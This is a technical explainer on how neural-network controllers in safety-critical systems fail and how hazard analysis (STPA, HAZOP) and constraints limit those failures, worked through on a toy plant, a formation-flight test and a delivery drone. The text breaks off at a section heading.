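# How neural-network controllers fail in safety-critical systems, and how constraints limit the failures

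## Neural controllers and the feedback loop

A neural-network controller is trained software that repeatedly reads measurements from a physical system and sends commands back to it. The system may be a satellite, a fighter aircraft or a diabetic patient wearing an insulin pump. Many such systems are safety-critical, a term the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses for systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment.

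Unlike most neural networks, a controller influences its own later inputs. Each command changes the state of the system, which affects the next measurement, so the network's mistakes alter the inputs it receives afterward. A network that labels photographs, by contrast, has no influence on which photograph it receives next. Many failures of neural controllers result from this feedback between commands and measurements.

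### Plant, state and stability

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. Its state is the set of quantities that, together with future commands, determine what the plant does next. For a turning satellite, these are its orientation, its rate of rotation and the speeds of the wheels that turn it. The controller computes commands from measurements of the state. The commands change the state, and the new state affects the next commands, so the plant and controller form a closed loop.

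An equilibrium is a state in which the closed loop stays once it is there. Engineers usually want to hold a quantity such as a heading, a temperature or a blood sugar level at an equilibrium, but disturbances keep pushing it away. The loop is stable if small deviations from the equilibrium stay small, and asymptotically stable if they also die out. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer et al., 2025) points out that some machine-learning researchers use "stability" to mean that a model keeps working when the data change, whereas control engineers mean a property of a system that changes over time. A network can be stable in one sense and not in the other.

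A very small plant is enough to show all this. Its state is a single number x, the distance by which some quantity has strayed from its proper value, and at each time step it obeys

next x = 1.1x + 0.1u

where u is the command. With no command, x grows by 10% a step, so a deviation of 1 becomes 2.59 after ten steps. Zero is an equilibrium, but an unstable one, like a pole balanced upright on a palm. Now let the controller command u = −3x. The next x is 1.1x − 0.3x = 0.8x, and after ten steps only 0.11 of the deviation remains.

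The −3 was one choice among many. For any linear law u = sx, with slope s, the plant gives

next x = (1.1 + 0.1s)x

and each step multiplies x by the same factor. *Introduction to Stability*, a set of university lecture notes, plots this kind of equation for factors of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.1: x decays, stays put and grows. A negative factor makes x change sign at every step, but the size still shrinks if the factor is above −1. Disturbances therefore die out exactly when −1 < 1.1 + 0.1s < 1. Subtracting 1.1 and multiplying by 10 gives −21 < s < −1.

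| Slope s | Factor per step | x after ten steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 1.1 | 2.59 |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 1.63 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| −11 | 0 | 0 |
| −21 | −1.0 | 1, after changing sign at every step |
| −22 | −1.1 | 2.59, after changing sign at every step |

At the two ends of the range, the deviation neither grows nor shrinks, so the loop is stable there but not asymptotically stable. The range has a lower end because pushing too hard also makes the loop unstable. A slope of −22, for example, always pushes x in the right direction, but so hard that x lands further out on the other side than it was before. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) is a textbook on feedback with a free electronic edition.

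### What the network computes

A neural controller replaces sx with a trained function. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025), the plant is a pole hinged to a cart. The network takes in the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular rate, and outputs a force. Real controllers can be larger, though not huge. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite controller that takes in 39 numbers, including the current orientation error and the error one second earlier, and passes them through three layers of 64 units. It outputs torque commands for three wheels once a second.

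Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass a positive input on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A network of these units is piecewise linear. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that within each region of inputs, its pendulum controller's command is a linear function of the measurements plus a constant. On the small plant, the graph of such a network's command against x consists of connected straight segments, each with its own slope. If the network commands zero at x = 0, the slope there determines whether small disturbances die out. Training sets that slope, but ordinary training does nothing to keep it between −21 and −1.

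### Three ways to get one

Imitation trains a network to reproduce commands recorded from an existing controller or a human operator. AIDANET, an insulin-dosing network, imitates a larger predictive control algorithm and replaces it. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that AIDANET needs 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's.

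Reinforcement learning trains a network without examples to copy. The network tries commands, a reward function scores the results, and training shifts the network towards commands that score well. Early attempts are bad, so engineers usually train the network in a simulator. Djebko and colleagues trained a satellite attitude controller entirely in simulation, for hundreds of millions of time steps, with a high reward for bringing the satellite within about one degree of its target and penalties for turning away. On 30 October 2025 the controller turned a 4.2-kilogram satellite in orbit, and after 114 seconds it was holding all three axes within a degree of the target. Djebko and colleagues call this the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit.

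A network trained in simulation learns the simulator's errors. In the pendulum work just mentioned, engineers trained a controller on a simplified linear model and then ran it on a more detailed model of the laboratory rig. The pole stayed up, but the cart moved past its safety limit of 0.2 metres. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) links industry's reluctance to deploy such controllers to the gap between simulation and reality, since they rarely work on hardware without further tuning. Training on the real machine narrows this gap. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026), a network trained on the actual hydraulic cylinder had errors 12 to 14% lower on three of four test signals than one trained only in simulation, and slightly higher on the slowest signal. The gain is useful but modest, given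 the trouble of letting a partly trained network control hydraulic equipment.

A network's weights can also keep changing while it controls the plant. *Fast Adaptive Neural Control of Resonant Extraction at Fermilab* (2025) proposes this approach for a particle beam. The controller has so far worked in simulation, and the plan is to keep retraining it against a continuously updated model of the accelerator.

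### Three jobs it can do

A network can do different jobs in the loop, whatever its origin. It may be the whole controller, as on the satellite, where it issues the wheel commands and a separate monitor can switch it off.

A neural network may instead add a correction to a conventional controller, usually a PID controller, which computes the command from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A PD controller omits the sum, and a PI controller omits the rate. HOPAS, an earlier project on a European Space Agency satellite, used its network to add such a correction, but according to Djebko and colleagues, full closed-loop control by the network never got beyond simulation and ground tests. In a similar arrangement, the hydraulic network adjusts the gains of a PI controller, which still computes the command. In a case study in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing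 and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), the network chooses waypoints to guide a spacecraft as it points a sensor at its target and away from the Sun.

A network may also serve as a model of the plant instead of issuing commands. *KlaskTron* (2026), which presents a robot platform, trained a network on twelve and a half minutes of recorded motor behaviour to predict the motor's next speed from its last ten steps. This network was then added to the simulator that trains the controller. Predictive controllers instead use a model while they run. At each step, they test possible commands on the model and apply the one with the best predicted result.

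Errors in a model affect the plant through the controller that relies on the model. Suppose a learned model of the small plant has a growth factor of 1.0, when the true value is 1.1. A designer who trusts the model might choose u = −0.5x and expect x to shrink by 5% each step, but on the real plant x would grow by 5%.

### Why engineers want them, and where they are

Djebko and colleagues sought an alternative to conventional controllers because these take a long time to design and are sensitive to errors in the model behind them. The National Academies' committee puts more emphasis on flexibility. A car on unmapped roads meets situations that nobody listed in advance, and learned components could widen the range of conditions in which a machine can operate. The insulin network was attractive because it needs very little memory.

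Proof that networks control better is harder to find. The satellite team compared its network with the PD controller already on board. That controller is a weak baseline, because its strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees and its designers had not particularly emphasized performance.

Most of the uses recorded in 2025 and 2026 are trials. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 with a pilot aboard, who can take back control by flipping a switch. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the company's own account, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights of another test aircraft. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes agents developed in simulation flying the Gripen E. All three announcements use the term "AI agent", which is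 broader than "neural network". In the trial of the insulin network, six adults each used it for a week.

### Why a low test error does not mean a safe loop

Machine-learning engineers normally judge a network by its error on a test set, which consists of examples they kept out of training. The 99% figure for the insulin network is this kind of measurement, showing how closely two dosing rules agree on a fixed set of glucose readings. Once the network controls the dosing, each dose affects later readings, and a comparison on fixed readings can't capture that effect. The week-long test with six adults did include this feedback loop, but on a very small scale.

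On the small plant, the two measures can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose two networks are meant to copy u = −3x, and an engineer tests both on states spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. One has a constant offset and commands −3x + 0.2, so its mean squared error is 0.04. The other responds too weakly and commands −0.5x. Its error is 2.5x, which is small because x is small, and its mean squared error is only 0.021. In the loop, the offset network gives next x = 0.8x + 0.02, and x settles at 0.1. The weak network, despite its lower test error, gives next x = 1.05x, so a deviation of 0.1 passes 1 within 48 steps and keeps growing.

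The danger of an error depends on how it varies with the state x, not only on its size. A constant error e in the command shifts the next state by 0.1e. With the −3 law, each shift shrinks by a fifth per step while new ones are added, so the total levels off at 0.1e/(1 − 0.8), or half of e. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for general plants, valid near the intended motion as long as the loop there is stable. An error that grows with x changes the slope, which determines whether the shifts shrink at all.

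This can also happen in plants that are stable to begin with, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved for imitation learning in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They constructed plants that are stable both on their own and under the expert's control, but on which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. The proof uses two plants that are indistinguishable in the recordings. Each has its own expert, whose commands would destabilise the other plant, so a network that copies the recordings well will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a plant, sending no commands, or random ones, did better in the long run than every trained network.

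These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe ways to avoid them. Plain copying is safe again if the recordings cover the states widely enough. On these plants, networks that commit to several commands at a time can also avoid the failure, as can a learner that knows how the plant responds. For example, someone who knows the small plant's coefficients, 1.1 and 0.1, can see that a slope of −0.5 is too weak, whatever the test results.

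Lippi simulated an unstable joint with an extra force that grows with the cube of its angle, and added a neural network's correction to a PD controller. The network's mean squared error on the training data was only 0.0001, but when its weights were frozen and the joint had to follow larger movements, 64 of 100 runs diverged, even though the PD controller was still running. The training movements had reached only about 0.3 radians, where the cubic force is negligible. Feedback and extrapolation (the network's output for inputs outside its training data) were therefore both involved, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Among the 36 runs that did not diverge, the PD controller with the network tracked the target better on average than the PD controller alone, with a mean squared error of 0.12 against 0.20.

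Loops with a network in them fail in a handful of recurring ways:

- The plant reaches states outside the training distribution, and the network extrapolates badly.
- Small errors in the commands feed back and build up until the state leaves its safe range.
- The network responds too steeply and the loop overshoots, as the small plant does below −21.
- Measurements or commands arrive late, so the command fits a state that has already passed.
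- The simulator or learned model differs from the plant, and training fits the network to the wrong one.
- Nobody wrote a limit into the training, and the network drives the plant past it.
- A network that learns in operation changes faster than the plant can settle.

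## Finding the hazards and writing them as constraints

These failures matter more in some machines than in others. A satellite that overshoots its target by two degrees wastes a little time, but an aircraft flying in formation may hit the one next to it if it overshoots its position. Engineers therefore start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the commands that could cause it.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson introduced Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a procedure for finding hazards and writing them as constraints. STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep the system out of a dangerous state, whether or not any part broke. This view suits neural controllers because a network can run exactly as trained and still drive the plant into danger.

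### The procedure, step by step

Analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that nobody involved would accept, such as a death, a wrecked machine or a failed mission. For the small plant, suppose the loss is equipment damage, which becomes possible once x goes above 1 or below −1.

The next step is to name the hazards, the conditions of the system that lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) repeats three tests for a hazard from Leveson's later work with John Thomas. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, not a component failure or a feature of the surroundings. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must also be a state to prevent, not one the system normally has to be in to do its job. "x is outside the range −1 to 1" passes all three tests. "The sensor is broken" fails the first because it describes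 a component, so it belongs among the causes. "x is not zero" fails the third because every disturbance moves x away from zero.

The analysts then draw a diagram of the control structure, showing each controller, the process it controls, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. The diagram also includes people who can give commands. For the small plant, the diagram contains only a network, an actuator, the plant and a sensor.

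With the diagram in hand, they take each command in turn and ask when it would create a hazard. A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it in the wrong situation, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products with machine learning in them, adds commands in the wrong order. All four basic types can push the small plant out of its safe range:

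| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Resulting x |
|---|---|---|
| Provided in the wrong situation | u = 3 at x = 0.8 | 1.18 |
| Not provided | u = 0 at x = 0.95 | 1.045 |
| Wrong timing | u = −9.9, calculated for x = 0.9, arrives when x is −0.1 | −1.10 |
| Wrong duration | u = −9.9, right for one step from x = 0.9, continues for three | 0, then −0.99, then −2.08 |

At x = 0.9, the command −9.9 is a good one because it brings x exactly to zero. It becomes unsafe only when it comes late or lasts too long. A list of forbidden commands can't account for timing or duration, so it would have to either ban −9.9 entirely or allow it even when it is unsafe.

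The next step is to look for causes, since each one needs a different remedy. A network might send no command at x = 0.95 because its computer has crashed, the sensor reads zero, or its training included no deviations that large.

Finally, the analysts write constraints that exclude the hazard. On the small plant the next x must lie between −1 and 1, so −1 ≤ 1.1x + 0.1u ≤ 1. Solving for the command gives

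−10 − 11x ≤ u ≤ 10 − 11x

Any command between −10 and 10 is safe for the next step when x = 0, but when x = 1 the command has to lie between −21 and −1. This constraint excludes every command in the table at the moment it would push x out of range. Something still has to enforce the constraint. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* assigns each constraint to at least one controller, which may be an automated safeguard or a human supervisor.

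### Older methods and a network without parts

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the parts of a system, write down how each part can fail (a valve can stick open or shut), and trace the effects of each failure up through the system. The method works well on the hardware around a neural controller, where a sensor can freeze or a processor can stop.

The method works much less well inside the network. Kurd and Kelly (2003) point out in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that an ordinary network spreads its behaviour across its weights in a way that people cannot interpret. No single weight has a separate function that could fail. An engineer can change one weight and simulate the effect, but this explains little about the rest of the network. The method also starts from failures, and a badly trained network may contain none, because every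 weight has the value that training gave it.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts instead from guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". Analysts attach these to a signal and ask what each deviation would cause. Kurd and Kelly describe a version for software that can reveal causes, consequences and warning signs nobody had considered. The guide words apply to the command at the network's output, so analysts can use them even though the network has no separate parts inside. "Less", for example, would prompt them to ask what happens if the controller responds too weakly. To work out that −0.5x is too weak for the small plant and −1.5x is strong enough, they also need to know how fast x grows.

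STPA also needs a model, but it links each command to the state that makes it dangerous and to the feedback behind it. These links are hard to establish for a neural network. Senczyszyn and colleagues observe that a network that takes continuous measurements can meet an unlimited number of situations, so analysts can't examine them all. Analysts also can't easily trace an unsafe command back through the network to its cause.

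### Have Leash: a formation flight on paper

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A piloted lead aircraft flies planned manoeuvres, and a network trained by reinforcement learning brings a second aircraft, the wingman, into formation with it. The wingman would carry a safety pilot and would be either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16.

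The network's commands pass through run-time assurance, a separate component that changes any command that would take the wingman too close to the leader or out of its permitted airspace. An envelope protection monitor tracks quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, and gives control to the safety pilot if one exceeds its limit. The pilot can also take over at any other time.

The analysis starts with five accidents, the paper's word for losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. A failed test counts as an accident partly because pilots would have to fly it again, at further risk. Six hazards can lead to these accidents:

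| Hazard | Accidents it can lead to |
|---|---|
| H1: the aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| H2: the aircraft loses control | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| H3: the aircraft leaves its allowed airspace | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage, consequences of entering prohibited airspace |
| H4: the aircraft manoeuvres too hard for its pilot or structure | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
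| H5: the aircraft does not keep its data until someone can copy it | Failed mission |
| H6: the aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | Failed mission |

Each hazard has a matching safety constraint, usually the hazard negated, such as "the aircraft shall maintain control" or "the aircraft shall not leave the allowed airspace". A computer can't check such a constraint until someone specifies the distances, limits and boundaries.

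Four soft safety constraints are more specific. The flight test would not strictly enforce them, since a brief breach may be harmless. Crossing the leader's jet wash quickly may do nothing, for example, while staying in it can make the wingman lose control. The four constraints are:

- Within 500 feet of the leader, the wingman keeps its nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail.
- Within the same distance, it flies no higher than the leader, so that the safety pilot can keep the leader in sight.
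- Between 100 and 300 feet, it avoids abrupt manoeuvres towards the leader and closes at less than 10 feet per second.
- It stays 50 feet away from the path the leader has flown in the last 60 seconds.

Translating such rules into mathematics can change their meaning. The formula for the closing-speed rule uses the difference between the two aircraft's horizontal velocities. A wingman moving sideways relative to the leader at 15 feet per second would therefore exceed a limit of 10, even while getting no closer.

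Interviews with the project's stakeholders also produced fourteen common-cause scenarios, which are known conditions that could lead to a hazard. They include icing, loss of GPS, a failed radio link, a pilot who loses consciousness and a wingman whose movements force the leader to change course. Only one scenario, an attacker gaining control of an aircraft, contributes to all six hazards.

### Following one hazard through the analysis

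The hazard of coming too close, H1, first appears at the network's output, where the unsafe control action is a command that would lead to a loss of safe separation. Hobbs and colleagues attribute this to the possibility that the network may have been trained without regard to safety constraints. The requirement is to penalize the network during training for breaching the soft constraints and the monitor's limits, to run the run-time assurance during training, or both.

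The analysis describes the same hazard in far more detail for the next component, the run-time assurance. It could send a command that brings the aircraft too close, perhaps because a position report is wrong or an operator has entered the wrong separation distance. It could also send a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots. The requirements include checking inputs against recent history and the aircraft's physical limits, and making units obvious to the operator.

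The run-time assurance could also find the right command too late, so it must finish its calculation within part of the time available. If it can't find a safe command, it should alert the pilot. The pilot may react late after losing sight of the leader, so the pilot should end the test if the leader stays out of sight for too long. Eleven of the 27 unsafe control actions on board the wingman are linked to H1, and only one of those concerns the network's own command.

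The paper lists four unsafe control actions and five requirements for the network's signal to the run-time assurance, and five unsafe control actions and sixteen requirements for the run-time assurance's signal to the next component. The paper gives no totals, but its appendix tables contain 69 unsafe control actions and 86 numbered requirements. Messages from the leader to the wingman account for 42 of each.

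A longer list doesn't mean a greater risk. The leader's list is long mainly because the analysts considered wrong and missing values for almost every item in its position report, from orientation to remaining fuel, while the network's is short because it had no separate parts inside it for them to examine. An engineer who judged danger by the counts would worry about the fuel reading and overlook the trained controller.

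Requirements can themselves introduce hazards. For example, one requirement is that the run-time assurance should use the last command it received if the network stops sending them. This is acceptable in Have Leash because the run-time assurance still corrects that command before it reaches the aircraft. On the small plant, repeating a command of −9.9 without such a correction takes x out of its safe range.

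The exercise led the team to add several feedback signals to the design and to require a check that each test begins far enough from the leader and the airspace boundary for the run-time assurance to work. But Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early work, and many depend on vague words such as "reasonable". Testers can't check a requirement to tolerate "small delays", for instance, until someone sets a numerical limit.

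### Looking for causes by experiment

Senczyszyn and colleagues try to go beyond saying that the network's training may have been inadequate. They keep the first step of STPA but divide the mission into phases instead of diagramming the system's components. Engineers train the network on the whole mission, then test it on each phase separately.

During these tests, the engineers deliberately disturb the loop. The disturbances they propose include measurements up to five frames late, commands up to five time steps late, sensors with up to half their field of view blocked, and winds up to 40 miles per hour. They look for statistical links between these conditions and unsafe commands. If the network performs poorly in wind, for example, they might add stronger wind to the training and a penalty for landing too fast. They then retrain and retest the network. They also use the results to define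 the conditions in which they consider the network safe to use.

The example is a small drone that delivers packages in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and leave the package within half a metre of its target. Its mission has three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. In the obstacle test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from an obstacle and must reach a point on the other side.

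Such tests can reveal dangerous combinations that nobody would have thought to list, but they can't show that no others exist, and Senczyszyn and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. Dividing the mission into phases may also cause the tests to miss failures. If the drone reaches the trees at a higher speed than it had at the start of any obstacle test, those tests may not reveal a failure that occurs at that speed.

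The drone example also shows how an analysis can list a hazard but include no constraint for it. The analysis lists three hazards: coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Both of its system-level constraints concern distance from obstacles, so the other two hazards have none. An engineer can catch such gaps by checking that every hazard has at least one constraint.

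### How often may a hazard occur?

None of these methods sets a limit on how often a hazard may occur. Civil aviation bases that limit on the hazard's severity. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may have a probability of up to one in a thousand per flight hour. Engineers divide these limits among the hardware components, but for software they have relied on careful development instead of failure probabilities.

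In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) extends the numerical approach to a learned component, though it is a network that detects "No Entry" signs at airports, not a controller. An earlier safety assessment limited the probability of missing a sign to 4 in 10,000 per flight. Because a flight encounters two signs on average, the target for the component is 2 in 10,000. Engineers can then calculate how often the network may miss a sign in a single image.

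A trained network that no longer learns gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so if it gets an input wrong once, it always will. Pai therefore defines the network's probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. For a controller, these input probabilities are hard to establish, because frequencies taken from recordings of another controller may not apply once the network takes over.

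### Four criteria for the network

Kurd and Kelly approached the problem from the network's side. Their four criteria describe how a network must behave before anyone can argue that it is safe enough for a particular job. Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, added failure modes to each criterion:

| Criterion | Failure modes |
|---|---|
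| The network maps inputs to outputs correctly | A valid input produces a hazardous output; a series of inputs makes the output jump |
| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Further learning makes a safe output hazardous; the network outgrows its memory; it responds too slowly; it can't learn all the required examples in time |
| It tolerates faults in its inputs | A flawed input leads to a hazardous output |
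| It does not create hazardous outputs | A fault in the network produces a hazardous output; the output is missing or outside its safe region |

The 2007 version replaces "correctly" with "safely" in the first criterion. Both versions allow the network to learn only part of the desired function, as long as engineers have dealt with the hazards in that part. This is sensible because engineers often choose a network when they can't write down the complete function.

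Applying the criteria still requires knowledge of the plant. On the small plant, the network that commands −0.5x responds smoothly and repeatably, and it never sends a command outside −10 to 10 while x is in its safe range. It fails only the first criterion, and people would notice that only if they compared its slope with the stable range.

Kurd and Kelly also argue that testing alone can't establish a correct mapping, and that engineers need to analyse the network's internal structure. They later proposed a constrained network built from readable rules for this purpose. For an ordinary network, the first criterion is still the hardest to satisfy.

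### Accurate outputs that cause harm

A network can contribute to a hazard even when its output is accurate. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) sort dangerous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether engineers expected them. "Accurate" means close to the correct answer or to the best choice under the training objective. "Expected" means the network performs in operation as it did in validation.

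Their examples of expected behaviour involve keeping a car in its lane. Suppose the training data contain no roads with old, removed lane markings. The network may then measure the distance to an old marking and send the car into the next lane, in which case its output is expected and accurate but hazardous. If the network uses the right marking but overestimates the distance, its output is still expected but inaccurate, and the car may again leave its lane.

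Unexpected behaviour can also be accurate. A collision-avoidance network for an uncrewed aircraft might learn that turning left earns the best reward. But when another aircraft suddenly appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to turn right, so a left turn could cause a collision. The fourth combination, unexpected behaviour with an error, includes a network that detects pedestrians well on average but misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background.

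The first combination also occurs on the small plant, when a network perfectly copies the weak law u = −0.5x that a designer chose from a wrong model. The fault is in the specification, which the network meets, so a failure modes analysis would find nothing wrong with the network.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that expected and unexpected behaviour share many causes. The distinction helps mainly in choosing a remedy. Engineers can reduce the hazards they anticipate with better training data, objectives and tests. For hazards they don't anticipate, they need safeguards that detect trouble during operation and recover from it. The categories are prompts for analysts, and Smith and colleagues do not claim that the list of causes is complete.

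### From hazards to checkable constraints

The small plant has one hazard, x leaving the range −1 to 1, which leads to seven kinds of constraint. The numbers below are for an actuator that accepts commands between −10 and 10.

| Constraint | On the small plant | Knowledge that supplies it | If that knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command range | u stays between −10 and 10 | Actuator specifications and the strength of the structure | If the actuator really stops at 0.8, it can't bring x back from 0.9; the next x is 0.91 |
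| Command rate | u changes by at most 2 per step | Actuator speed and the loads the structure can bear | If someone sets the limit at 0.2, x can start at 0.9 with u at 0 and pass 1 in two steps |
| Sign and monotonicity | u pushes x towards zero, and harder as x moves away | The direction in which the actuator moves the plant | With reversed wiring, −3x acts as 3x and multiplies x by 1.4 each step |
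| Correct equilibrium | u = 0 at x = 0 | The balance of forces at the desired state | If an unknown drift adds 0.1 per step, the −3 law settles at x = 0.5 |
| Limits on state | x stays between −1 and 1, so u stays between −10 − 11x and 10 − 11x | The point at which damage begins, and a model of the plant | If x grows by 20% a step instead of 10%, the supposedly safe u = −1 at x = 1 gives 1.1 |
| Valid input region | The network controls only while measured x is between −1 and 1 | The range of the training data and of the sensor | A sensor stuck at zero passes the check while the real x grows by 10% a step |
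| Response time | A new command arrives at every step | The plant's speed and the longest computing time | Without commands, x goes from 0.5 to beyond 1 in eight steps; with 20% growth it takes four |

Constraints that need little knowledge tend to remain valid when the numbers are wrong. The sign constraint requires knowing only the direction of the actuator's effect, so it holds whether x grows by 10% a step or by 30%. But it also guarantees less, since −0.5x and −22x both push in the right direction and the loop is unstable with either. Even the assumed direction may be correct in only part of the operating range. For example, tilting a wing further upwards increases its lift until the wing stalls, and then lift falls.

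Limits on state need the most knowledge, because the controller has to act before the plant reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a wingman that is still at a safe distance from the leader but is closing too fast for any available command to prevent a collision. The small plant has the same problem if its actuator stops at 0.8, because any x between 0.8 and 1 is inside the safe range but keeps growing whatever the controller does. Engineers therefore look for an invariant set, which is a set of states that the available commands can keep the plant inside forever. For the small plant, this set runs from −0.8 to 0.8. A controller constrained only by the outer limit of 1 will act too late.

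The test aircraft considered for Have Leash already have several of these kinds of safeguards. Their monitors may check how far and how fast the elevator, ailerons and rudder move, and whether airspeed or structural load exceeds a limit. The proposed requirements add a common clock for the network, the airframe and the run-time assurance, as well as checks on incoming position reports. Sign, monotonicity and equilibrium constraints, however, describe the network's response across many states. A monitor that checks one command at a time can't establish them for the whole network, so engineers have to build them in or check them before use.

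### What constraints cost

Constraints may remove the performance that made a network attractive, as Kurd and Kelly acknowledge. If engineers let a network learn during development but not in operation, they can reason about its fixed behaviour, but the network can no longer adapt. Kurd and Kelly warn against constraining a network too much, though they don't measure how much performance is lost.

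A constraint doesn't reduce performance if the best controller already satisfies it. On the small plant, excluding slopes outside −21 to −1 still allows a slope of −11, which removes a deviation in one step. Adding a safety margin does reduce performance. If an engineer allows nothing steeper than −5, the response is slower, and about a fifth of the deviation is left after three steps. But the margin helps if the actuator is twice as strong as the engineer believed. A slope of −11 then acts like −22 and makes the loop unstable, while a slope of −5 acts like −10, and each step leaves only a tenth of the deviation.

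Have Leash treats lost performance as a hazard. If the envelope monitor hands control to the pilot while the aircraft is safe, the test ends early and the team loses data (hazard H6). A larger buffer between the run-time assurance's limits and the monitor's would make these interruptions rarer but leave the network less room to fly. Hobbs and colleagues leave the size of that buffer and the acceptable rate of false alarms to the design stage.

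## Failures outside the training data

Training data cover only some of the states a plant can reach. Training adjusts the network until its commands are close to the right ones in those states. In other states, the commands depend on the type of network and on weights that no training example affected.

A ReLU network computes a function made of a finite number of straight pieces, so in every direction the last piece goes on forever. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this last piece tends to begin almost as soon as the training data end. Straight lines fitted to the outputs of trained networks outside the data explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved, for very wide two-layer networks under idealised training, that the slope settles to a constant along any direction from the origin. A ReLU network therefore can't continue a curve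 indefinitely. The trained networks failed to follow quadratic, cosine and square-root functions outside the data, and researchers had reported similar failures on simple polynomials in 1992. The cubic force on Lippi's simulated joint is another such curve.

In a tanh network, each unit's output levels off at −1 or 1, so the whole network's output flattens far from the training data. Xu and colleagues found that these networks extrapolated well when the target was tanh-shaped and the data covered a wide enough range, but did badly on other targets.

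A network can extrapolate differently from its individual units. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU whose output approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network that diverged on both sides. A likely reason is that some units in a trained network flatten in one direction and others in the opposite direction.

### Two networks with the same test score

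Suppose a network commands exactly u = −3x on the small plant for every x between −1 and 1, where all its training data lie. An extra ReLU unit outputs zero up to x = 1 and x − 1 beyond it. Adding 2.5 times this output to the command gives a slope of −0.5 above 1, while adding 4 times the output gives a slope of +1. The extra unit outputs zero on every training example, so its multiplier has no effect on the training error, and training does not change it. Both networks have zero error on any test between −1 and 1.

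When x is above 1, the next x is 1.05x − 0.25 with the first network and 1.2x − 0.4 with the second. An x of exactly 5 therefore stays constant with the first network, as does an x of exactly 2 with the second. If x starts below that value, it shrinks until it is back in the range of the training data, and if it starts above, it grows without limit.

| Slope of the command above x = 1 | Next x | States that never return | x after ten steps, starting from 2.5 |
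|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.8x | Above 10, where the actuator is too weak | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | 1.05x − 0.25 | Above 5 | 0.93 |
| 0 (flat, like a tanh network) | 1.1x − 0.3 | Above 3 | 1.70 |
| +1 | 1.2x − 0.4 | Above 2 | 5.10 |

For any outer slope s above −1, the point of no return is (3 + s)/(1 + s). Leaving the range from −1 to 1 is already a hazard on this plant, but the outer slope determines whether the excursion ends or becomes a runaway. A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the output can change with the input, would not help here. All the dangerous slopes in the table are gentler than −3, so the bound would allow them all.

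The example shows what the data permit, which may be worse than what training usually produces. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide ReLU network learns a straight-line target everywhere if enough examples cover every direction from the origin. The law u = −3x is a straight line, and data on both sides of zero cover both directions, so idealised training would give a slope of −3 everywhere.

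A neural network can extrapolate a linear function well if its training data cover every direction of the input space, but this condition is harder to meet with more measurements. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors outside the training data when they held one input constant during training or restricted some inputs to one sign. If all the recordings used to train an aircraft controller come from flights with the same fuel load, fuel load is a constant input of this kind. Many plants also need commands that depend nonlinearly on the measurements, and the result for linear functions doesn't apply to them.

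### Ways out of the data

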